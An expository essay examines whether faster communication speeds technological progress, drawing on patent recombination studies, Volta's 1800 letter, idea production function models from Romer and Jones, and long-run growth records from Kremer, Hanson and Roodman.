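# How the speed of communication affects technological progress, from human generations to machines

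## The question and the ideas it rests on

Technological progress depends on people building on each other's work. To use a material, device or method that somebody else found, an inventor first has to learn of it, perhaps from a journal or a colleague. Knowledge flow, the passing of an idea or result from whoever has it to someone who can use it, is therefore one plausible influence on how fast technology improves. In 1800 news of a discovery crossed Europe at the speed of horses and sailing ships, and now it crosses the world in seconds. If the speed of communication matters much, invention should have sped up with the post, the telegraph and the internet, and it might speed up far more once the researchers are machines that can share what they know almost instantly.

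That line of thought runs through five claims, and evidence can count for or against each of them separately.

1. Inventors make new technology mainly by recombining old ideas.
2. Ideas have to travel before anyone can recombine them.
3. Faster travel therefore means faster progress.
4. Machines exchange ideas far faster than people do.
5. Research by machines would therefore outpace research by people.

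Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, argued for the early part of this chain in 1998. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Technological acceleration*, he called the long wait between one scientist writing an idea down and another reading it "the major bottleneck of scientific innovation", and he thought fast transmission removed it. As evidence, he pointed out that the typewriter, first patented in 1714, took until the end of the nineteenth century to become common, whereas CD players and video recorders spread in about ten years. This shows how quickly buyers take up a finished product, but it is weak evidence of how quickly inventors come up with the next one.

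His companion page, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity*, gives the doubling time of scientific discovery as about 15 years and adds that better communication is shortening it. The page also describes the view of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who expected computers to continue the acceleration until the doubling time reached zero. Heylighen warned readers not to take such models too literally. Max Roser reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023). He argues that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so artificial intelligence might compress decades of change into a year. Someone could accept Roser's conclusion and still think that the speed of communication contributes little to the acceleration.

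### Where new technology comes from

The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as the making of new combinations. A common example is Gutenberg's printing press, which *Recipes and Economic Growth* breaks down into movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Examples can be chosen to fit the idea, so it helps to count across many inventions. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes the Patent Office assigns to what is new in each patent. There are about 161,000 codes, some of them very narrow, such as the one for using superconductors above 30 kelvin to measure or test things.

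Over the whole period, 77 per cent of patents had two or more codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent by the end. Roughly 60 per cent of new patents had a set of codes that no earlier patent had. That proportion barely changed in two centuries, even though new codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870. The Patent Office recodes old patents whenever it adds a code, so the early figures are not simply the result of there being fewer codes at the time.

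These counts give a slightly better hinge the same weight as the laser, which opens them to a serious objection. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas*, scored 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024 on two scales. Atypicality measures how far a paper combines distant areas of knowledge. Disruption measures how far later authors cite the paper in place of earlier work. Papers that scored high on one scale tended to score low on the other, across fields, periods and team sizes. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix is in the top 1 per cent for disruption, while the 2001 draft of the human genome, which extended existing knowledge, is in the bottom 13 per cent.

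Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come from replacing a dominant idea, and they note that breakthroughs have not kept pace with the explosive growth in the number of scientists and papers. Citations are a rough guide to importance, and scientific papers are not technologies. But if the finding carries over to technology, recombination accounts for most inventions, though perhaps not the most important ones. Ideas would still need to travel, because scientists have to know about an idea to overthrow it. Watson and Crick, for example, cited Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's triple-helix model, which had come out the same year as their own paper and has drawn more citations than any other work they cited.

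### Whether travel is the bottleneck

Programming contests let researchers watch borrowing as it happens. In the contests analysed in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, entries drew on an average of 49 original sources, and those that drew on more tended to score closer to the current leader. The correlation was modest (−0.25 between the number of sources and the gap in score). Borrowing also grew as the contests went on, so later entrants had both more to copy and longer to improve. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar order of events for whole technologies. The texts about two technologies begin to share vocabulary before the technologies are combined in a patent, so knowledge seems to move between them first.

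But even if progress requires ideas to travel, the speed of travel may not be what limits it. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models economic growth in which new ideas come from reconfiguring old ones. In the model, ideas become abundant, and growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to develop them into usable form. If that is right, the step from "ideas must travel" to "faster travel means faster progress" is the weakest in the early part of the chain.

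*Innovation in the collective brain* describes innovation as emerging from whole societies, through luck and small improvements as well as recombination. In *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022) identify three influences on its rate: how many people there are and how closely they connect, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how varied their ideas are. They argue that any of these can also reduce innovation. For instance, people in closely connected groups tend to conform, so more contact can leave them with fewer different ideas to combine.

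### Three clocks

Arguments about communication and progress often confuse three lengths of time. A generation is the average age gap between parents and children. Delay is the time between one person finding a result and others being able to use it. A trial lasts for one round of idea, test and result.

A new mutation passes only from parent to child, and the child must grow up before passing it on, so genes spread at the pace of human generations. *Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments reveals population differences* cites an estimate of 26 to 30 years for the long-run human generation. At that rate, ten steps of inheritance take nearly three centuries.

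Learned knowledge doesn't have that restriction. As Perreault explains in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), it passes from parents to children, but also from older people to unrelated younger ones and between contemporaries, and people can improve it on purpose before they pass it on. A professor can learn a technique from a student in an afternoon. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* adds that people learn from one another much faster than births and deaths occur, and that imperfect copying can produce something new each time. Technologies can still change slowly. Perreault found that they change faster than animal bodies, but he also notes that Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. We also can't tell from the mechanics of inheritance whether scientists really do change their minds, or mostly die and are replaced by people with other ideas.

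The difference between delay and trial time is easiest to see in a real letter. On 20 March 1800 Alessandro Volta posted a four-page account of his pile, the first electric battery, from Como in northern Italy to Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society in London. *The invention of Volta's Pile and its diffusion in Europe at war* (Fabbrizzi, 2023) traces what happened next. The letter arrived in late April, after about five weeks. Banks showed it to friends, including the surgeon Anthony Carlisle, who stacked 17 silver half-crowns with zinc discs and wet cardboard and on 30 April called in the chemist William Nicholson. That day they saw fine bubbles around a wire, and Nicholson recognised the smell of hydrogen. On 2 May they ran a larger version with river water. People without a friend at the Royal Society waited longer. The Society heard the full paper, Volta's *Account of electricity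 excited by contact and conducting substances of different kinds*, on 26 June and printed it in September. The delay was therefore about five weeks for Carlisle and six months for a reader of the journal.

By 1900 the post was several times faster, even over a longer route. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books (2008), drawing on a 1903 atlas, says a letter from New York to London took eight days in 1899. Chemists could also send urgent messages by telegram. Today an e-mail takes a few seconds. Forty days is about three and a half million seconds, so the delay has shrunk by a factor of roughly a million since Volta posted his letter.

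The million-fold cut in communication delay has not brought a similar cut in the time a chemist waits for a result. Williams, Pickett and colleagues (2026) report in *Query Matters* that making a new compound in drug discovery takes six reaction steps on average. If each step takes a day, which they call a significant underestimate when the chemistry needs working out, and in-house testing takes up to a week, one round takes about two weeks. Nicholson and Carlisle had an answer in three days, though stacking coins is much easier than making a new drug molecule.

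What the faster message is worth then comes down to arithmetic. Computer scientists use a rule called Amdahl's law, which *Bridging the Gap* applies to cycles of design, building and testing in biology. If a process takes a total time T, and one stage that used to take S becomes k times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

T / (T − S + S/k).

Suppose a chemist waits for a letter and then does 13 days of laboratory work. Each round takes 53 days with a 40-day post, 21 days with the mail of 1899, and 13 days with e-mail. The million-fold improvement in message speed makes the round about four times faster, and 32 of the 40 days saved had already been saved by 1899. The true gain could be smaller, because real chemists do other work while they wait. It could also be larger if a quick message saves somebody a month on an experiment that has already failed elsewhere.

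### What a message can carry

A channel can be fast by having a short delay or by having high bandwidth, which is the amount of information it carries per second. It can have either without the other. An electrical signal crosses an ocean almost at once, but the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took more than sixteen hours to transmit a single message from Queen Victoria, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. A ship full of mail has a long delay but high bandwidth, because it carries a library's worth of paper.

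Heylighen's calculation in Principia Cybernetica Web doesn't separate delay from bandwidth. He calculates that a letter of 10,000 characters that spends a month on horseback travels at 0.03 bits per second, compared with 300 million for optical fibre. But a rider carrying a hundred such letters would have a hundred times the bandwidth and still take a month. The delay was what mattered for Carlisle, who needed only four pages, but a researcher who needs a colleague's complete measurements may care more about bandwidth.

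Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by working with someone who has it, such as how a mixture should look just before it is ready. Volta's pile required very little of it, which helps explain why the pile spread so quickly. In 1780 Edward Nairne, a London instrument maker, had difficulty repeating one of Volta's earlier experiments, and Volta sent detailed instructions through Earl Cowper, as Cordingley and Porter recount in *Letter 7 from Alessandro Volta to George 3rd Earl Cowper*. This was a mild case, because Volta could write down more detail once he knew that Nairne was stuck. When the expert cannot identify the missing detail, faster mail does not help, and someone has to travel so that the two can work together in person.

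### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Even a complete record of letters and inventions would not show that one caused the other. Comparing the years before and after a new means of communication is not enough, because other things change in the same years, including other means of communication. Kaukiainen (2001), in *Shrinking the world*, found that average dispatch times around the world fell to about a third of their 1820 level by 1860, and that much of the improvement came before the electric telegraph. Anyone who compared invention before and after the telegraph could easily attribute to it the effects of faster mail, railways, schooling and a growing population.

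A natural experiment gets round part of this problem. It is a real event that changes communication for some people and not for others, so researchers can compare the two groups. Suppose a telegraph line reaches one town but not another much like it. Patents rise from 100 a year to 150 in the connected town, an increase of 50 per cent, and from 80 to 112 in the unconnected town, an increase of 40 per cent. Researchers would then attribute only the difference of 10 percentage points to the telegraph. If they had looked at the connected town alone, they might have attributed the full 50 per cent to it.

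That answer is only as reliable as the towns are similar. Companies build lines where they expect business, so the connected town may have been about to boom anyway. Its inventors may also write to friends in the other town, in which case both towns gain and the comparison understates the effect. The evidence is most convincing when something unrelated to invention, such as the shape of a coastline or a broken cable, determined which place got the faster connection.

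## What growth theory says about faster communication

If a telegraph line raises a town's patents by 10 per cent, the town's lead over its unconnected neighbour could stay at 10 per cent permanently, or it could widen every year. Economists call the first a level effect, a one-time gain in how much people know, and the second a growth effect, a lasting rise in how fast knowledge grows. The two can look similar after ten years but differ greatly after two hundred. Whether faster communication produces a level effect or a growth effect depends mostly on the value of one exponent in an equation.

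### The idea production function

An idea production function gives the rate at which new ideas appear, based on the number of researchers and the stock of ideas they already have. Economists usually write it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

where

- A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the amount researchers add to it each year;
- L is the number of researchers;
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is overall;
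- λ (lambda) measures how output responds when more researchers work at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. With λ = 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many;
- φ (phi) measures how output responds to the existing stock. With φ = 1, each researcher's output rises in proportion to the stock. With φ = 0 the stock makes no difference, and below zero a larger stock makes new ideas harder to find.

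In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), the economist Charles Jones says we should expect λ to be below 1 because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If two teams make the same discovery, they add only one idea. φ combines two opposing effects. Past discoveries help people make new ones, which economists call standing on shoulders. But people also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond where each fish is harder to catch than the last.

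The equation contains the whole stock of ideas, rather than the stock per researcher, because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Paul Romer built his theory of growth on this property in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), and pointed out that copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. So once somebody has an idea, the main obstacle to others using it in their own research is that they haven't yet learned of it.

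### Romer and Jones

Romer set both exponents to 1. Dividing the equation by A then gives the growth rate of knowledge, g:

g = δL

When φ = 1, a fixed number of researchers keeps knowledge growing at a constant rate, and adding researchers raises that rate permanently. Romer's example is an engineer who gets more done than an equally educated engineer did a century earlier, because the later engineer can draw on a hundred years of solved problems. Setting φ = 1 builds in unbounded growth, which Romer acknowledged was "more like an assumption than a result". He chose it partly because it made the algebra easier, and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking.

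Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. If g = δL and the number of researchers keeps rising, growth should keep accelerating, and in the twentieth century it did not. He therefore let φ be less than 1. Dividing by A now gives

g = δL^λ / A^(1−φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g, so

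g = λn / (1−φ)

With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and the number of researchers rising by 1 per cent a year, knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year in the long run, whatever the value of δ. Making every researcher twice as productive speeds up growth temporarily and leaves the stock of knowledge permanently larger than it would otherwise have been, but growth eventually returns to 2 per cent. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth gradually falls towards zero.

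Another family of models, described by Jones (1998) in *Growth*, avoids endless acceleration while keeping φ = 1. In these models, research improves particular product lines, and new lines appear as the population grows. If the number of lines rises exactly in step with population, each line keeps the same number of researchers and improves at a steady rate. Anything that makes those researchers more productive then has a growth effect again. Jones objected that this needs both φ = 1 and an exact match between product lines and population. If lines multiply more slowly than people, growth accelerates without end, as in Romer's model. If they multiply faster, growth again depends on population alone.

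### Where communication can enter

The equation has no symbol for communication. Romer began with one researcher who has access to some portion of the stock of ideas, then assumed that every researcher has free access to all of it. Without that assumption, communication can affect the equation in three ways.

Faster communication can raise L by bringing in people who could not contribute before, though each newly connected region adds to L only once. In Romer's version, doubling L doubles the growth rate. In Jones's, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, it eventually quadruples the stock of knowledge and leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Most countries already draw on a shared stock of knowledge. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that growth in Luxembourg and Singapore doesn't come only from their own researchers' ideas, so the L that matters is closer to the world's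 total.

Communication can also reduce duplication, because an inventor who hears that a device exists has no need to invent it again. If faster news removed a fixed share of wasted work, it would act like a rise in δ, which has only a level effect when φ is below 1. But faster news might instead weaken the tendency for duplication to get worse as a research community grows. That would raise λ, which appears in Jones's formula for long-run growth, so communication could raise growth permanently even with φ below 1. With φ = 0.5 and n = 1 per cent, a rise in λ from 0.8 to 0.9 would lift long-run growth from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent a year.

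And communication can shorten the delay before an idea is usable, which takes a little more work to analyse.

### Cutting the delay from 20 years to one

The numbers in this example are an original illustration, not published estimates. Suppose researchers can use only ideas that are at least τ (tau) years old. The stock they work with is then A(t−τ), the stock as it stood τ years ago:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A(t−τ)^φ

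Bambi and Licandro (2011), in *Endogenous Growth and Wave-Like Business Fluctuations*, put a delay in the same place in a model of Romer's type.

Take φ = 1 and λ = 1 first. When knowledge grows steadily at rate g, the stock of τ years ago is e^(−gτ) times today's, which gives

g = δL e^(−gτ)

The factor e^(−gτ) is the share of existing knowledge that researchers can use. If δL is 3 per cent and the delay is 20 years, researchers can use only 67 per cent of existing knowledge, so growth is about 2.0 per cent. With a one-year delay they can use 97 per cent, and growth is about 2.9 per cent. Growth stays at that rate as long as the number of researchers stays constant.

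Now take φ = 0.5, with researchers increasing just fast enough to give 2 per cent growth. The delay multiplies the usable stock by a constant, so it drops out of the long-run growth rate just as δ did. What it changes is the level. On the steady path,

gA = δL^λ (A e^(−gτ))^φ

and solving for A shows that the stock is proportional to e^(−φgτ/(1−φ)). Cutting τ from 20 to 1 therefore multiplies it by

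e^(0.5 × 0.02 × 19 / 0.5) = e^0.38 ≈ 1.46

Knowledge ends up 46 per cent above where it would have been, and growth is 2 per cent a year, as before. At that rate, knowledge takes 19 years to grow 46 per cent, so people eventually reach each new level 19 years earlier than they would have, and never get further ahead than that.

The exponent φ determines how much a larger stock of ideas raises the output of new ones, and so whether the faster growth lasts. With φ = 1, a stock that is 10 per cent larger raises each year's output of ideas by 10 per cent, which is just enough to keep the stock growing at the faster rate. With φ = 0.5, it raises output by only about 5 per cent, so the initial gain in the growth rate fades.

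The increase in growth wears off very slowly, though. Growth jumps from 2 to about 2.4 per cent when the delay falls, and half of the eventual gain takes about 75 years to arrive. The table shows the stock of knowledge as a multiple of what it would have been if the delay had stayed at 20 years.

| Years after the cut | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.28 |
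| 200 | 6.1 | 1.39 |
| Eventually | no limit | 1.46 |

A historian with 50 years of data would see faster growth in both columns and could easily mistake a level effect for a growth effect. The boundary between the two is also less sharp in practice than in the algebra. With φ = 0.8, the eventual gain is a factor of about 4.6, spread over several centuries, so nobody alive at the time of the cut would notice that the gain had a limit.

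The illustration is unrealistic when φ is negative. The delayed equation then implies that faster news slows research, because it gives researchers more ideas and the formula treats more ideas as a handicap. But only one of the two forces in φ depends on news. Researchers have to hear of a tool before they can use it, while each easy discovery leaves one fewer to make, whether or not other researchers have heard of it.

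Applying the delay to the tools alone makes more sense. If φ = 0.5 is a tool effect of 1 minus a depletion effect of 0.5, the same cut in delay more than doubles the stock of knowledge, instead of raising it by 46 per cent. If φ = −2, a tool effect of 1 minus a depletion effect of 3, the gain is about 14 per cent. Jones (2021) found that φ = −2 roughly fits US productivity data if λ = 1.

### How much delay there is to remove

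*How High Are the Giants' Shoulders* (Caballero and Jaffe, 1993) estimated how long ideas take to reach other inventors, using a random sample of 12,592 patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1992 and some 80,000 citations to earlier patents. The paper fitted a curve in which an inventor's chance of having seen an idea rises with the idea's age, while the idea's usefulness falls as newer ideas replace it. The estimated delay averaged between one and two years, though the patents cited work that was 16 years old on average, because old ideas stay useful. A citation shows that somebody knew of the earlier patent, but not that they had the tacit knowledge to make it work, so the delay before an idea is fully usable may be longer.

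Longer estimates of the delay usually include more than the time ideas take to spread. Bambi and Licandro cite an estimate that academic knowledge takes roughly 20 years to affect productivity, but much of that time is probably spent developing products and persuading people to adopt them, which faster communication would do little to shorten.

If Caballero and Jaffe are right, there was not much delay left to remove even before the web. Cutting the delay from a year and a half to zero raises growth from 2.87 to 3 per cent in the φ = 1 example, and raises the level of knowledge by about 3 per cent in the φ = 0.5 example. Delay can't fall below zero, so this part of the gain from faster communication is limited. The limit matters less in a fast-moving field, because more of the knowledge there is recent. With a one-year delay, researchers would not yet have seen about 2 per cent of knowledge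 if it grew by 2 per cent a year, or half of it if it doubled every year. Caballero and Jaffe found a similar effect in their model, where faster invention makes each researcher less productive because more of the relevant work is too recent for others to have seen.

Delay also has effects that the simple equation leaves out. In Bambi and Licandro's model, firms decide how much research to fund, and a longer delay gives them less reason to fund it because the reward comes later. The delay can also make growth come in waves. A burst of discoveries makes the economy richer only once the new products are in use. People then put some of the extra income into research, and the next burst follows after another delay. With numbers chosen to match the US economy, the model's cycles never die out.

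### Time spent catching up

All of these equations assume that an idea is usable as soon as it arrives, but somebody has to read it first, which takes time away from inventing. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) modelled this trade-off in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*. Each of N researchers has a level of knowledge, represented by a whole number. At random moments, on average once per unit of time, each researcher either innovates and moves up one level, or assimilates and copies the level of a colleague who is further ahead. The community advances as a travelling wave, with a few people at the front and the rest spread out behind them.

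In the high-information version everyone knows who is ahead. Researchers at the front innovate, and everyone else copies someone at the front. Right after a new step only one person is there, so the chance that the next action is another new step is 1/N. If somebody copies instead, two people are at the front and the chance rises to 2/N, and so on. The chance that n actions go by without a new step is

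(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − n/N)

The same product appears in the birthday problem, the puzzle about how many people must enter a room before two of them share a birthday. For a large community the wait averages √(πN/2) actions. Since the community takes N actions per unit of time, the front moves at a speed of about

√(2N/π)

A hundred researchers advance the front about 8 steps per unit of time and ten thousand advance it about 80, so a hundredfold increase in people gives a tenfold increase in speed. The faster the front moves, the more often everyone else has to catch up, so the share of actions that are new steps falls from about 8 per cent among a hundred researchers to less than 1 per cent among ten thousand.

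These diminishing returns come from the time it takes to absorb what others have done, since news in the model travels instantly. If absorbing work took no time, all N researchers would always be at the front and the speed would be N, or 100 steps instead of 8 for the smaller community. By an extension of this calculation, a large community would advance about ten times as fast if its researchers absorbed work 100 times faster but invented no faster. Having 100 times as many people would produce the same gain. This suggests that a technology that helps people understand a result sooner could be worth far more than one that delivers it sooner.

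In the low-information version, nobody knows anyone's level, including their own, and researchers who copy pick a colleague at random. The community's speed now has an upper limit, however large the community gets. In Nunn and colleagues' formula, that limit is about 1.44 times the speed of one person who innovates all the time, and reaching it requires spending about 28 per cent of actions on copying. Two researchers do best when they spend about 5 per cent of their actions on copying, which raises their speed by about 6 per cent. Ten thousand people who know whom to learn from are therefore more than 50 times as fast as ten thousand who do not, even though both groups have equally fast connections.

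The model is very simple. It represents knowledge as a single line, so nobody can explore a dead end or combine two fields, whereas Nunn and colleagues expect real knowledge to be more like a branching tree. Catching up by fifty levels takes no longer than catching up by one. Copying can't reduce the variety of ideas, because there is only one direction to go in, so the model leaves out the danger that well-connected groups conform too much, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues emphasise.

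### What theory cannot settle

Romer wrote that whether research opportunities are running out is "an empirical question that this kind of theory cannot resolve". Eight years later, Jones said much the same about choosing between the rival families of models. That choice requires estimates of the exponents, which growth records alone don't determine. In Jones's formula, λ = 1 with φ = −2 gives the same long-run growth as λ = 0.5 with φ = −0.5. Temporary effects can also dominate for generations. Jones attributes only about 20 per cent of US growth since 1950 to population growth, the only source of long-run growth in his theory. Most of the rest came from better education, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can go on rising for ever.

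Even a clear fall in output per researcher has more than one possible explanation. The usual one is that the easy ideas have already been found. In the high-information model, though, output per researcher falls as the community grows because people spend more of their time catching up, even though each new step is exactly as hard as the last. Communication could reduce the time spent catching up by helping researchers find and absorb the right work sooner, but it could do much less about a shortage of easy ideas.

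## Long-run records of technological acceleration

If faster communication raises growth permanently, the effect should be easiest to see in very long records, where temporary gains have had time to fade. Such records do show technology speeding up. In Max Roser's timeline for Our World in Data, the control of fire came 2.4 million years after the first stone tools, while the moon landing came only 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. But a timeline depends on which inventions its maker chooses, so economists measuring the acceleration have mainly used world population and world economic output, which they can estimate for any date.

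### Population as a measure of technology

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used world population from one million BC to 1990. He assumed, like Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people and not to richer people. Population growth then shows how fast technology was improving. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that everybody can use the result. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast, so population itself grows twice as fast. In symbols, with p for population and c for a constant,

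(1/p) dp/dt = c p

This is faster than exponential growth, in which the relative growth rate of p would stay constant. The solution is p = 1 / (c(T − t)), which goes to infinity as t approaches the date T.

The estimates fit this pattern until recently. Population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year from the year 1 to 1600. Growth reached about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then slowed. Kremer attributes the slowdown to rising incomes.

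This model requires communication, but the communication can be slow. Kremer treats the world as one pool of inventors because fire, iron tools and the domestic dog had thousands of years to spread. He also fitted a more general version, in which the exponent written as λ in the idea production function could take any value. He found that it was about 1 or higher, whereas Jones expects less than 1. One possible explanation is that people in larger populations exchange ideas more, which makes up for duplicated research. The economist Simon Kuznets had suggested something similar about cities. Kremer warns, however, that the data do not allow a precise estimate of the exponent.

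### The regions that rising seas cut off

Kremer's other test comes closer to a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions all began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared them in about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

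| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to starting population, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance once in 24 times, or once in 120 with Flinders Island included.

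Besides chance, the result could reflect differences between the regions in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. Kremer's equation also predicted a population density of about 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, roughly a sixth of the estimate in the table. And the test can't separate the effect of belonging to a larger population from the effect of being able to learn from more contemporaries, because people in the Old World had both advantages.

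The main limitation of this comparison for studying speed is that it contrasts some contact with almost none. An invention might take centuries to cross the Old World, and the Old World still came out far ahead. The test therefore supports the claim that ideas must travel, but it can't measure the gain from cutting a 40-day journey to a few seconds. Britain's history suggests that the kind of contact can matter too. Britain fell behind after the sea cut it off from the continent around 5500 BC. According to Kremer, immigrants then brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, so in both cases the knowledge arrived with people who already had the skill.

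### A series of steps or a smooth curve

Kremer's equation describes continuous acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson thought history looked more like a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) used figures for world output, mostly from DeLong (1998), who had worked them out from population, since income per person barely changed for most of history. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with estimates from genetic studies, which gave him 54 data points going back to two million BC.

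He combined an old kind of growth, x, with a new kind, y, using the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

A value of a above 1 makes the change from one growth period to the next sudden, and a value close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit had three periods. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period and every 909 years in the farming period, and the change between them was quick (a = 2.4). The industrial period has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the transition to it is so gradual (a = 0.094) that around 2000 the world economy was still doubling only about every 15 years.

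Hanson suggested that communication might be what distinguishes the industrial period. Farmers spread seeds and tools from neighbour to neighbour, whereas scientists pass on knowledge through networks of specialists who may live far apart. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. So the network was growing at roughly the modern pace long before the economy was. This is weak evidence, as Hanson says, because he was looking for anything that doubled every 6 to 15 years, and a match within such a wide range could easily be a coincidence.

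Hanson also projected that if the next period speeds up by as much as the earlier ones did, output would double every week or two. A later version of his paper shortens this to days. The projection is based on very few past transitions.

David Roodman returned to the smooth curve in a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation. He started at 10,000 BC, partly because earlier figures are so uncertain and partly because, he argues, a better handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants before people could talk. If so, language freed technology from the pace of human generations, tens of thousands of years before the first letter or telegram.

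Roodman's equation makes the growth rate proportional to output raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and follows Kremer's pattern if B is 1. In a reply to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Roodman gives an estimate of about 0.55. At that value, an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. He added random shocks to allow for events like the Black Death, and the fitted model still reaches infinite output around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't expect this to happen. He points out that innovations spread around the world instantly in the equation but take time to adopt in reality, and that such delays are enough to rule out infinite output.

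The model's errors are more useful for judging the effect of communication. Roodman fitted the model to the data up to each date and compared its forecast with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90 per cent of the simulated paths, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the past half-century fell well behind the long-run trend. But output was already unusually high in 1820, before there were any commercial telegraph lines, and population growth has also been slower since 1990, so these errors don't establish that the telegraph sped up growth and the internet did not.

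### How reliable the early figures are

Most of this work depends on one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Kremer used it for nearly all dates after 10,000 BC, DeLong and Hanson reused those figures, and Roodman starts from the same 4 million people. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) argues that the atlas's numbers for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones wrote that there is almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but still gave a figure. They gave 35 per cent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

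Some of the guesses are circular. McEvedy and Jones preferred their world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted the rising curve they expected. They also estimated some populations from what they thought the local economy could support, so those figures can't be independent evidence about the economy. Kremer pointed out that three other sets of population estimates gave similar results. Guinnane replies that the atlas agrees with earlier world totals largely because McEvedy and Jones made it agree.

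The overall acceleration probably survives this criticism. Even if the figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC were wrong by a factor of three, average growth since then would still be far faster than in the hundreds of thousands of years before. But the criticism does undermine the detail needed to choose between Kremer's curve and Hanson's steps. McEvedy and Jones assumed roughly constant growth until the late Middle Ages, which would hide any gradual acceleration before then and make the later acceleration look more sudden. In his reply to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He adds that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may teach us no more than informal argument.

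### Science and practical knowledge in English print

Printed texts offer a more direct record of knowledge flow. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that modern growth began when knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to make things started to improve each other. In the case of water wheels, engineers such as John Smeaton tested questions raised by disputes in physics, and their measurements helped physicists correct their theories. The improved wheels captured 60 to 80 per cent of the water's energy, up from about 30 to 40 per cent for traditional designs.

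Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested Mokyr's idea on about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then averaged 55 words and served as short summaries. Koschnick used a language model trained on historical texts to measure how similar any two were in meaning. He counted a title as innovative if it resembled the next 20 years of work in its field more than it resembled earlier work. To measure borrowing from science, he checked whether a practical title was closer to recent scientific work than similar earlier practical titles had been. He measured scientific titles' borrowing from practical work in the same way. He compared titles from the same field and year.

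Before 1720, practical works that borrowed more from science were less innovative. Koschnick suggests that the science was often wrong or immature. For instance, engineers who believed that nature abhors a vacuum expected a suction pump to raise water to any height, but it fails above about 10 metres. From about 1740, practical works that borrowed more from science were more innovative, as were scientific works that borrowed more from practical knowledge. For 1760 to 1779, twice as much borrowing was associated with innovation scores 10.6 per cent higher for practical works and 8.3 per cent higher for scientific works. Koschnick ran the same test on borrowing from 44 other subjects, including poetry and law, and none showed as large an effect in those years.

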